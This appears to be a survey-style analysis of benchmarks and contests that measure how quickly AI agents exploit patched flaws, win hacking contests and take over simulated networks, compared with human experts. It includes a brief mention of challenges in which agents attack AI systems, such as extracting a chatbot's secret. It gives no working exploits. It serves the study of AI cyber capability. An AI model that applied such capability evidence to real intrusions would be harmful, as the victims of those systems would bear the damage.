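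The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, even though the researchers spent about as much on it as on all their Firefox work. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. *ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, somewhat supports their caution. Mythos Preview managed to run its own code using 18 of 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (44%), while the other eight models tended to stall at earlier stages. Mythos Preview had the same success rate on Anthropic's Firefox patches, which makes it less likely that Anthropic chose an easy set of flaws. But *ExploitBench* also tested only the engine, not the whole browser.

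### Program files with no description of the flaw

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agents received the old and new program files without source code, an advisory or any other hint about the flaw. They had to trigger the flaw and then exploit it to read a secret file on a test server running the old version.

| Model | Crashes (of 100) | Exploits (of 100) | Average time per flaw | Agent-hours per exploit |
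|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | 2.13 hours | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | 1.26 hours | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | 5.80 hours | no exploits in 580 hours |

The last column shows each model's total time divided by its number of exploits. This gives a better idea of an attacker's wait than the average time per flaw, which includes all the runs that failed. Claude Opus 5 needed about twice as many hours per exploit as GPT-5.6, although it finished its runs sooner and so had a lower average time per flaw. An attacker with many agents would care more about how many of the flaws the model can exploit than about either figure.

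Repeating the runs helped, though less than it would have if failures were independent. On a subset of 20 flaws, a single run with GPT-5.6 produced an exploit 11.7% of the time. If runs were independent, the success rate within three runs would be 31%, but the actual rate was 25%. With only 20 flaws, the difference could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with the model being unable to exploit some flaws regardless of the number of runs.

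The patch seems to have helped. On the same number of flaws, GPT-5.6 built five exploits when it had both versions and two when it had only the old one. A written description of the flaw did not improve its results on 50 flaws. The researchers examined all 26 successful runs and found that the patch had led directly to the exploited flaw in 17. In several others, the agent decided that the patched flaw was of little use and looked for a different one in the old version. The times therefore include some searching for new flaws as well as work on known ones.

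In the main test, the programs lacked several protections that software makers commonly switch on. Wijayadi and colleagues then rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, this time with the protections on, and it exploited only two. Some of the drop would have occurred in any rerun because single runs vary so much, and a few attempts failed because of problems with the test server. Even so, the hours per exploit would probably be much higher against well-protected software. The researchers caution that their test does not directly measure the time to exploit a newly released patch.

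### From Linux fixes to Android phones

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) kept protections switched on in its test. Android phones run a modified version of the Linux kernel, and fixes appear in Linux's public source code long before they reach the phones. For the Google Pixel phones and flaws in this study, the median delay was 181 days. The agent, again running on GPT-5.6, had to find out whether a Linux flaw also affected Android and then write an ordinary-looking app that took full control of the device.

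Most of the fixes were useless to an attacker. Shehada and Qian started with 10,301 Linux flaws from January 2024 to September 2026. Automatic filters and reviews by a language model reduced these to 152. The agent triggered 38 of them from an ordinary app and built working exploits for 17.

The median time for those 17 was 14.3 agent-hours, and most took less than a day. This is closer to working time than to elapsed time, because it includes the time the model spends writing, using tools and waiting within a turn, but not the gaps between turns. It also excludes the screening of the other ten thousand, since timing starts only when the agent begins trying to trigger the flaw.

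The median also leaves out failed runs, which were probably longer. Of the 21 failures, 16 ended because the agent reached its spending limit. The average failure cost about 2.6 times as much as the average success. If time rose in proportion, an attacker who could not tell in advance which flaws the agent could exploit would have used most of their agent-hours on failures. A higher limit might have turned some of these failures into slow successes, which would raise the median.

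Adapting an existing exploit to other systems was much easier than building one. The agent succeeded in all 34 attempts to adapt an exploit to another version of the Android kernel, typically for 4–10% of the cost of building the original. It also succeeded in 12 of 14 trials on real Pixel phones. The distinction McQueen and colleagues drew in 2005 between writing an exploit and using a ready-made one therefore still matters for agents. An attacker may need most of a day to build an exploit for the first phone model but far less time to adapt it to the next.

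### Exploits in 15 minutes

A year earlier, two Israeli researchers had attracted attention with a much faster system. It took 10 to 15 minutes per flaw, according to *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, a post one of them wrote under the name valmarelox. The system read the advisory and the patch, wrote an exploit and tested it, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It had produced ten working exploits when the post appeared, and Fanatical Futurist's *AI helps criminals exploit CVE vulnerabilities 5 minutes after publication* (2025) later reported 14.

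The flaws were in software packages that other programs build on, so the system wrote a small vulnerable program around each package and attacked that rather than a real application. At first it sometimes accidentally put a new bug into its test program and exploited that instead of the original flaw. The researchers added a check that the exploit failed against the patched package, which catches this error but does not make the test program more realistic.

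The flaws were also simpler. They included a mistake in how a Ruby package handles encrypted messages and a gap in a Python package that is supposed to filter out dangerous data. An attacker who understands such a mistake can often exploit it fairly directly. Exploiting a memory error in a browser or a kernel usually takes many more steps, each of which can crash the target. The post doesn't report the number of attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated. The 10 to 15 minutes also exclude the weeks the researchers spent building and adjusting the system.

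Still, a quarter of an hour is plausible for simple flaws, and the model that achieved it was far weaker than those of late 2026. Other projects have automated parts of the same work. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes a team of agents that starts from a CVE record. The system in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) receives only a Linux kernel patch and tries to trigger the flaw it fixes, a task that researchers had previously thought too hard for language models.

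The tests end at such different points that their times cannot form a single ranking:

| Test | What the exploit had to do | Time | Runs behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| valmarelox | Work on a small program that the system wrote itself | 10–15 minutes | Typical run |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Run code in the standalone JavaScript engine | 1–12 hours | Fastest times from three attempts, for eight of 18 flaws |
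| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Gain full control from an ordinary account | Up to 18 hours | Fastest of three attempts, for eight of 21 flaws |
| Shehada and Qian | Gain full control of Android from an ordinary app | 14.3 hours | Median of 17 successes, pauses between turns left out |
| Ament and colleagues | Read a visitor's file through the complete browser | 12 hours | Fastest attempt; all six versions fell within 48 hours |

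The agents mostly needed between a few hours and two days to exploit targets with modern protections. Times reported in minutes usually refer to a crash or a simple flaw.

### How long people take

Xiao and colleagues compare their results with three figures for how long people took. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry worm spread around the world in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. Dividing a month by Mythos Preview's first hour would make the agent more than 700 times as fast as people.

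That ratio means very little, because the human figures are calendar times from a patch or disclosure to an attack or a publication, and nobody recorded how long anyone worked. WannaCry is an especially poor example. Its makers used an exploit from the US National Security Agency, leaked in April 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, rather than building one from the patch. The 59 days are mostly the time it took for the finished exploit to leak and for someone to put it into a worm. With Citrix Bleed, attackers had been using the flaw for weeks before the patch came out, so the two weeks measure how long the public waited for an exploit rather than how long a skilled person needed to write one.

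Mandiant's figure covers more flaws, but it too includes any time before attackers started work. Attackers may also have exploited a flaw earlier without anyone noticing. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites earlier researchers who warn that dates of first exploitation are rarely public, or known only to the month or quarter.

Other records suggest that people can write exploits in much less than a month. The same paper cites a study of 75,807 CVE records, about 4% of which had public exploit code. The median time until this code appeared was two days, while the mean was 91, because a minority of flaws took very long. The median probably overstates how fast people are, since they tend to write exploits for flaws that look easy or important, and some of that code may only trigger the flaw. But it is at least as relevant as Mandiant's figure, and using it would reduce the agent's advantage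 from a factor of hundreds to about 50 for the fastest Firefox exploit and about four for the slowest.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, reports that the whole interval from disclosure to attack has not noticeably shortened. This is consistent with the laboratory times, since building the exploit may be only a small part of that interval and few attackers may yet have been using agents to build exploits.

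None of these tests compared agents fairly with experts, which would require giving experts the same patches, tools and definition of success, and recording all their hours, including those spent on failures. Shehada and Qian came closest. They looked for published exploits for the 38 Android-relevant flaws that their agent could trigger, and found them for ten. Without access to those exploits, the agent built its own for seven of the ten flaws and ran out of budget on the other three. It also built exploits for ten flaws that had no published exploit. This is decent evidence that the agent works at the level of people who write kernel exploits, but the check did not measure how long those people took.

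Wijayadi and colleagues write that this kind of work has traditionally taken an expert days or weeks, which allows a very rough comparison. If that means two working days to four working weeks, the expert needs 16 to 160 hours. The agent needed 14.3 agent-hours for Android, so in working time it would be between about equally fast and 11 times as fast. In elapsed time, it would be roughly 2 to 40 times as fast as a person who works nine to five and takes weekends off, provided that its pauses between turns are short. These ratios apply only to flaws that the agent can exploit, and in the Android test it could exploit fewer than half of those it could trigger.

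## Timed hacking contests between agents and people

Hacking contests give agents and people the same puzzles and the same time limit, which none of the patch tests did. By early 2025, agents could keep up with good amateur teams. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that four of seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges in a contest held that March by the research group Palisade and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. Organisers of later contests have also compared speeds.

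### NeuroGrid

The NeuroGrid contest ran on Hack The Box's platform for 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 challenges from nine fields of security. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for corporate security chiefs, compares the 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. AI-assisted teams were 3.2 times as likely as human-only teams to solve the average challenge. Among all teams that solved challenges, they were also 1.4 times as fast, and in the top 5% they were 4.1 times as fast. But the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, including three that no AI-assisted team solved, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

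People directed the AI teams. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes running the fifth-placed AI entry. 0ca solved nothing by hand, but chose the models, started the runs and prompted the agents to try something else when they gave up. To save money, 0ca began with a free model on six machines and moved to stronger models later. 0ca first used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the last day, and it solved four more challenges, two of them rated hard. If solve times were measured from the start of the contest, those four include about two days before 0ca first used GPT-5.1.

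For each challenge, Hack The Box took the median solve time among the teams that solved it. A few extremely slow solvers hardly affect this median, but it leaves out every team that tried and failed. Suppose ten teams try a challenge, three solve it after two, four and six hours, and the other seven run out of time after 72 hours. The median among solvers is four hours, even though most of the teams would have needed more than 72.

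This method usually favours the side that fails more often, which in NeuroGrid was mostly the human side. On the very easy challenges, AI-assisted teams had a solve rate of 42.6% and human-only teams 19.1%. The median AI solver was therefore slower than about 21% of all AI teams, while the median human solver was slower than only about 10% of all human teams. Because the human solver ranked higher among all teams on its side, the comparison may understate the AI teams' lead on these challenges. How much depends on how many teams tried and failed, and how many never opened the challenge. On the three challenges that no AI team solved, the bias favours AI, because without an AI time these challenges drop out of the speed ratio.

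The measured times also depend on when the clock starts, which Hack The Box doesn't define in the briefing. In a later report on other contests, Hack The Box counts from the start of the event. If it did so here, a human team's time on a challenge would include sleep and work on earlier challenges. An AI team with enough machines can start all 36 challenges at once, so part of the 4.1 would come from running agents in parallel rather than from each agent's speed.

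The figure of 4.1 also comes from few teams. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it compared about six AI teams with 48 human ones. The figure of 1.4 is even less reliable, because Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says the AI-assisted teams were "marginally slower on average" across all solving teams. Both could be correct if one compares medians and the other means, since a few very late solves, like 0ca's on the last day, can raise a mean a lot. NeuroGrid is therefore decent evidence that the best AI-assisted teams were faster than the best human-only teams, but weak evidence about ordinary teams.

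Hack The Box sells training and recommends in the briefing that companies train their staff to direct agents. This may help explain why the cover features the 4.1 figure so prominently, but it is no reason to doubt the counts.

### Contests in 2026

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers three annual contests for company teams.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median solve, counted from the start of the event | 26.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 13.8 hours |
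| Teams that solved every challenge | 2 | 3 | 15 |

Hack The Box considers AI a leading cause of the faster solves, but acknowledges that the challenges, the competitors and their tools also changed. About four-fifths of the drop in the median came between 2024 and 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now. So agents probably account for less of the drop than the comparison of 2024 with 2026 suggests, though chatbots may have contributed.

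In the 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an account for an agent. These accounts submitted 4.2% of all flags in the contest, but people could also use AI and submit the flag themselves, so AI's real share was probably higher. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* says the strongest teams had simply adopted AI already, so their ranking doesn't prove that agents made them better.

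Other contests have become too easy to separate the best teams. At the security conference BSides San Francisco in 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). Shapira reports that 16 of 688 teams reached the maximum score a year later. Veria Labs, the team listed first, ran several models on each of the 52 challenges and used a coordinating program to pass useful findings between the models.

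An agent did less well at Codegate, a contest held in Seoul in July 2026. It was the first AI entrant to reach the finals and finished 18th in the general division, according to the Korean news report *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). The teams ahead of it may also have used AI, since 유 reports that how teams combined several AI models was decisive for winning.

It is therefore becoming difficult to measure how fast people are without AI. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of data from student contests run by Carnegie Mellon University in *Skill or Shortcut*. In 2026, the median time to a student's first solve of a hard challenge was five minutes, which probably reflects the speed of the students' AI tools. Some of NeuroGrid's human-only teams may also have used AI. Hack The Box doesn't explain how it kept chatbots out of those teams, and Include Security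 recalls that almost half the players at BSides San Francisco had ChatGPT open in 2025. If some human-only teams did use chatbots, the published ratios understate the gap between AI-assisted teams and people working without AI.

### AIRTBench and the 2,400-hour puzzle

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger speed advantage for agents, of more than 5,000 times on hard challenges. It used 70 challenges from a training site run by the security company Dreadnode. Each challenge involves attacking an AI system, for example by getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Most of the 12 models had ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 steps per attempt. On the challenges with published human times, agents' solve times ranged from a few seconds to 26 minutes, while the average solve times for people ranged from half an hour to 2,439.9 hours.

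The five people who solved this challenge took 2,439.9 hours on average, or almost 102 days. Dawson and colleagues don't define the human hours, but they are most likely calendar time, from when a user opened the challenge to when they submitted the flag. If they were working time, the average would be 305 eight-hour days, well over a year of full-time work on one puzzle, which is hard to believe.

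The averages for easier challenges fit this reading. Of the users who tried one called bear4, 82% solved it, in 41.6 hours on average. The models that solved it took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. More than 40 hours of work seems far too long for a puzzle that most users solve, but a few long breaks could easily produce such an average. If nine out of ten people solve a puzzle in two hours and the tenth takes a break and finishes 17 days after starting, the average is about 43 hours.

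A different problem with the agent times is that they leave out failed attempts. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the turtle challenge in 8.9 minutes, but in only one of ten attempts. At that rate, one success takes ten attempts on average. Across all challenges, Claude's failed attempts had about four times as many messages as its successful ones. If failed attempts on turtle took proportionally longer, nine failures and one success would take about 5.8 hours.

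People who solved turtle took 1,296.5 hours on average. Suppose, purely for illustration, that this included eight hours of actual work. The ratio then depends almost entirely on which times go into it:

| Human time | Agent time | Agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,296.5 hours, as published | 8.9 minutes, successful attempt only | about 8,700 times |
| 1,296.5 hours, as published | 5.8 hours, with failed attempts | about 220 times |
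| 8 hours of work, assumed | 8.9 minutes, successful attempt only | 54 times |
| 8 hours of work, assumed | 5.8 hours, with failed attempts | 1.4 times |

The last row probably understates the agent's advantage, because it still leaves out the people who failed. Only four of the 69 users who tried turtle solved it. Someone who hired testers one after another until one succeeded would also pay for the hours worked by those who failed. The published data aren't enough to determine which ratio is closest to the truth, but they don't support a claim that the agent needed thousands of times less working time than people.

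No such ratio includes the two challenges that took people longest (2,439.9 and 2,099.3 hours), because no model solved them. Across all the models, 1.8% of attempts at hard challenges succeeded, compared with 31.7% of attempts at easy ones. The models dated from early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute by December 2026.

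The AIRTBench results may also be distorted because almost all the challenges were public, so the models may have seen solutions in their training data. In a different test that Shapira cites, agents solved 14.4% of challenges in a fixed, older set but only 6.3% in live contests with new ones.

### Novices, experts and a known starting point

In a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, people had eight hours to solve hacking challenges with the help of chatbots. Participants ranged from novices to technically skilled people, some with a security background. They almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers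 gave them simple instructions that reflected no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

If someone was still working after eight hours, the study shows only that they needed more time than that. The agents were therefore more than eight times as fast on those challenges, but the true figure could be ten or a thousand. The comparison also doesn't cover specialists, so it is better evidence of how much an agent can help a non-expert than of how an agent compares with a professional attacker.

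One model also used progress that a different model had already made on a target, so its solve time was shorter than it would have been on an untouched system. Real attackers could sometimes benefit in the same way if a company doesn't fully clean up after an earlier break-in.

*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, compares AI agents with an experienced penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems. The ten challenges were modelled on real flaws in company websites, and the tester solved them all beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine, usually for less than $1 per success. The tenth required looking for information on a separate public website, which the agents never tried.

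In the main test, an agent received the address of one website and knew that it contained a flag. In a second version, it received only the domain that hosted all ten challenges and had to decide where to look. Agents solved fewer challenges in the second version, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites without following up promising leads, whereas the tester concentrated on those leads. Wiz Research and Irregular published costs but not times. If time rose in proportion to cost, an attack that takes 20 minutes with a known starting point would take 40 to 50 minutes without one.

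They also used an agent to investigate a real break-in at one of Wiz's customers. The agent spent about an hour and 500 tool calls looking for the weakness that had let the attacker in, and didn't find it. A human investigator found it in about five minutes, but had watched the agent fail and so knew which approaches to avoid. The agent had also started with three directories from an earlier, smaller search, and kept looking there. The case is better evidence that a bad starting point can greatly delay an agent than that people are 12 times as fast. All three models date from 2025, and later ones may be better at searching beyond the starting point they are given.

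### Counting only the solved tasks

The main objection to speed ratios is that they usually leave out the tasks an agent failed to solve. Anthropic gives an example from a contest that Airbnb held for technology companies in June 2025. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges within an hour, which put it in fourth place. Over the next two days, it solved only two more and dropped to 39th out of about 180 teams. The median time for the 15 challenges it solved is under an hour, but Claude didn't reach 15, half of all the challenges, until sometime in those two days.

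In an invented example of how much this can distort a comparison, a person and an agent each have up to eight hours for each of seven challenges.

| Challenge | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| C | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| D | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| E | 4 hours | Unsolved after 8 hours |
| F | 5 hours | Unsolved after 8 hours |
| G | 6 hours | Unsolved after 8 hours |

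The agent's median time for the four challenges it solved is nine minutes, and the person's median for all seven is three hours. Comparing these medians makes the agent look 20 times as fast. A comparison of only the four challenges that both solved is a little fairer. The person's median falls to 90 minutes, and the agent is ten times as fast. This still leaves out the three challenges on which the agent spent 24 hours without success.

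Survival analysis keeps the failures in. Medical statisticians use it for trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, so that their survival time is known only to exceed a certain length. An unsolved challenge can be treated the same way, as a time of "more than eight hours". The usual estimate of the share of challenges still unsolved at time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

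where $t_i$ is a time at which the agent solved something, $d_i$ is the number of challenges it solved at that time, and $n_i$ is the number it was still working on just before. For the agent, $S$ falls to 6/7 after three minutes, 5/7 after six and 4/7 after 12. It then stays there until the agent solves challenge D after six hours, when it falls to 3/7. The median is the time when $S$ first reaches one half or less, so it is six hours for the agent and three hours for the person. On this measure, the agent is half as fast as the person.

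The method can also handle runs that end early. Suppose the model's service crashes after an hour of work on challenge G. G counts as unsolved until the crash and then drops out of the count. Just before the agent solves D, the count is therefore three challenges instead of four, so $S$ falls to 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. This is reasonable if the crash had nothing to do with the challenge. It would be wrong if the agent gave up because it was stuck, since such runs are less likely than others to have succeeded later.

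A simpler approach is to report how many challenges each side solved within fixed time limits:

| Time limit | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 1 hour | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 2 hours | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 4 hours | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| 8 hours | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The agent is ahead of the person for the first two hours, level for the next hour, and behind from three hours on. A contest with a single time limit would not show this change, and the choice of limit could determine who won.

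In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between teams of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. Each team attacked the other's machine while defending its own. Of 46 attempts, 13 (28.3%) gained initial access and one gained full control. These figures include failed attempts, but they can't include attacks that would have succeeded after the 15 minutes ended.

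The most useful measure depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. Someone looking for any vulnerable system can tell the agent to give up after 12 minutes and move on. On the seven invented challenges, the agent would then solve three in 69 minutes, or one every 23 minutes, including the time spent on failures. The person needs about three hours per success, so the agent is about eight times as fast for this attacker. An attacker who wants to get into one particular system can't move on if it proves difficult. If that system resembles challenge F, the person gets in after five hours, while the agent is still trying after eight.

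## Tests on whole networks

A network gives an attacker many ways in, and breaking into one machine is usually only the first step. An agent can finish quickly because it found a few easy flaws and gave up, so its running time means little unless we also know how far it got.

### People and agents on a university network

Lin and colleagues (2025) compared professionals and agents that had an ordinary student's access to the university's computer science networks. Participants had to find and document as many security flaws as they could. The score combined the severity of each flaw with the difficulty of finding and exploiting it. The study therefore measures how much each participant found in roughly ten hours, not the time-to-compromise. All ten professionals found at least one flaw that gave system or administrator access.

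Lin and colleagues wrote the ARTEMIS scaffold themselves. In it, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 and once with a mix of models, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and CyAgent is a simpler scaffold for security tests.

| Participant | Running time | Valid findings | Score |
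|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | About ten hours over up to four days | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 16 hours, ten of them scored | 9 | 95.2 |
| Median professional | About ten hours over up to four days | 6.5 | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 16 hours, ten of them scored | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | Under 20 minutes | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Just under two hours | 4 | 23.6 |
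| CyAgent, GPT-5 | Just under two hours | 4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS with mixed models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Three other scaffolds found nothing, because two refused the task and one got stuck during reconnaissance.

Codex stopped after 17 minutes, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025), an account by one of the study's co-authors. It produced one valid finding every four minutes, compared with one every 67 minutes for the better ARTEMIS run. Codex would not have kept up that pace for ten hours, which would have meant finding about 141 flaws, nearly three times as many as all ten professionals found together. Codex and CyAgent mostly reported what a scan had turned up, sometimes after one further check, and then declared the job finished. Their short running times therefore show how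 early they gave up rather than how fast they could take over a network.

ARTEMIS kept running because its scaffold continues the run after the model first signals that it is done. The scaffold summarises the work so far, clears the model's memory and starts a new session. GPT-5 ran for 17 minutes in Codex and 16 hours in ARTEMIS, so running time depended largely on the software around the model.

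With GPT-5, ARTEMIS worked about 35 times as long as Codex but scored only 38% higher. With a mix of models, it scored far higher in the same ten hours. Each combination ran only once, so a repeat could change these differences, but longer runs seem to help mainly when the model can get past the easy findings.

Jones also reports that only one person submitted findings after eight hours, and that only ARTEMIS was still submitting them after 8.5. This is weak evidence of how long a determined human attacker would persist, because the professionals received a flat $2,000 for an engagement of about ten hours and had no financial reason to keep looking.

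ARTEMIS usually had longer gaps between findings than people did. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that it can sustain long tasks, but an agent that spends hours on dead ends would have the same gaps. ARTEMIS also spent some of the time reproducing findings before submitting them.

ARTEMIS made up for this pace by running several sub-agents at once without a break, with an average of 2.82 and a peak of eight. If the average held throughout, ten hours of elapsed time contained about 28 hours of sub-agent work, or roughly three hours per valid finding in the better run. The best professional found 13 flaws in about ten hours, or one every 46 minutes, so each sub-agent was probably slower than a good tester.

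Parallel work also meant that fewer leads got lost. One professional noticed a directory server worth investigating but never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS sent a sub-agent after such leads immediately. But ARTEMIS also moved on quickly. On one type of device, 80% of the professionals found a way to control the attached Windows machines, while ARTEMIS reported minor faults and missed it. The method required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS did badly.

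Among the people, the time they spent typing did not predict success, perhaps because some of them left long scans to run unattended.

In a follow-up, ARTEMIS received hints about four flaws it had missed, with up to two hours for each level of hint. It found each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was recognising promising weaknesses rather than exploiting them. If so, better judgement about where to look could save a model much more time on a large network than writing faster would.

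The models all date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The test was also easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked, so neither the people nor the agents had to slow down to avoid detection.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks instead, which lets it run the same attack many times and check, without outside judges, whether the attack took over the network. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

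In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. AISI has tested many models since.

| Model | Complete takeovers | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None reported | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given |
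| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports those for Kimi K3. By the time of the joint assessment, four closed models had completed the range, and the best two had done so in six and seven of ten attempts. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest of AISI's ranges (see the section on contests).

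Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the range, but too few to rank models with similar results. Even the rise from three successes to six between versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range modelled on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The first version had never completed it, so this is better evidence of an improvement.

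An attacker could make up for a low completion rate by running several attempts in parallel. If attempts are independent, three runs of a model that succeeds 60% of the time give a 94% chance of at least one takeover. A model that succeeds 10% of the time needs 22 runs for a 90% chance.

Kimi K3 succeeded once even though it is poor at writing exploits. It built none for the 100 flaws in Wijayadi and colleagues' test, and UK AISI / CAISI found that it never got as far as running its own code on any of the 41 flaws in *ExploitBench*. Taking over a weakly defended network therefore seems to be a partly separate skill. An attacker can often use passwords and badly configured systems instead of exploits, so a model that writes exploits slowly may still take over such a network quickly.

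Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards. It completed the range about three months after Mythos Preview first did, a little less than the usual delay of four to seven months that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates for open models. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which doesn't show that it had caught up with Mythos Preview.

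AISI does not report how long the attacks took, and it limits each run to 100 million tokens rather than a number of hours. If that limit counts what the model reads as well as what it writes, the duration can be roughly estimated. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of notes and results each time it acts could act about 1,000 times. If each action took about 28 seconds, the average for a step in the developers' logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the run would last about eight hours. With 50,000 tokens per action it would last 16 hours, and with 200,000 it would last four. It is therefore plausible that agents take over the network in less than the expert's 20 hours, but this estimate is far too rough to give a speed ratio.

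Average progress can't be converted into hours either, because the steps differ in difficulty. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, or 53%, but that doesn't mean it did 53% of an expert's 20 hours of work.

The range is also easier than a typical company network. The agent starts with access to the network, so the measured time excludes breaking in from outside. AISI notes that the range has no active defenders or defensive software, and that agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI add that the range's designers built in a path to full control. An attacker on a real network may search for days without knowing whether such a path exists.

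### How time horizons work

Like METR, AISI estimates time horizons for models, but at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. It had only two ranges when it made the estimates, so it based them on its separate suite of narrower tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a single system.

The calculation starts with an expert time for every task. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and asked for estimates on the rest. Models then attempt the tasks with at most 2.5 million tokens each. Success usually becomes less likely as the expert time rises, and the horizon is the expert time at which the chance of success falls to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes, so AISI would expect the model to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite.

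A simple curve shows how much the choice of 80% matters:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time $t$, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $b$ is 1, success is 80% at a quarter of $h$, so a model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, compared with 32 minutes if $b$ is 2. AISI's 80% horizons therefore look much lower than the 50% horizons METR usually quotes, even for a model equally good at both kinds of task.

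In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Growth at that rate follows

$$H(m) = H_0 \times 2^{m/4.7}$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the start and $m$ is the number of months since. The horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, so 16 minutes become 94. AISI's estimate from November 2025 had been a doubling every eight months, which would turn 16 minutes into only 45. The two estimates were made three months apart, and within a year their forecasts differ by a factor of two. The newer figure doesn't depend on any single model, however. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2.

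Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by so much that the suite could hardly measure them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth every time after AISI removed the token limit. When a model almost never fails, its success rate doesn't drop to 80% at any task length in the suite, so its true horizon could be 15 hours or 150.

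AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the measure usable for a little longer by making models fail tasks they could otherwise solve. It also means the horizons understate what an attacker with more money could do.

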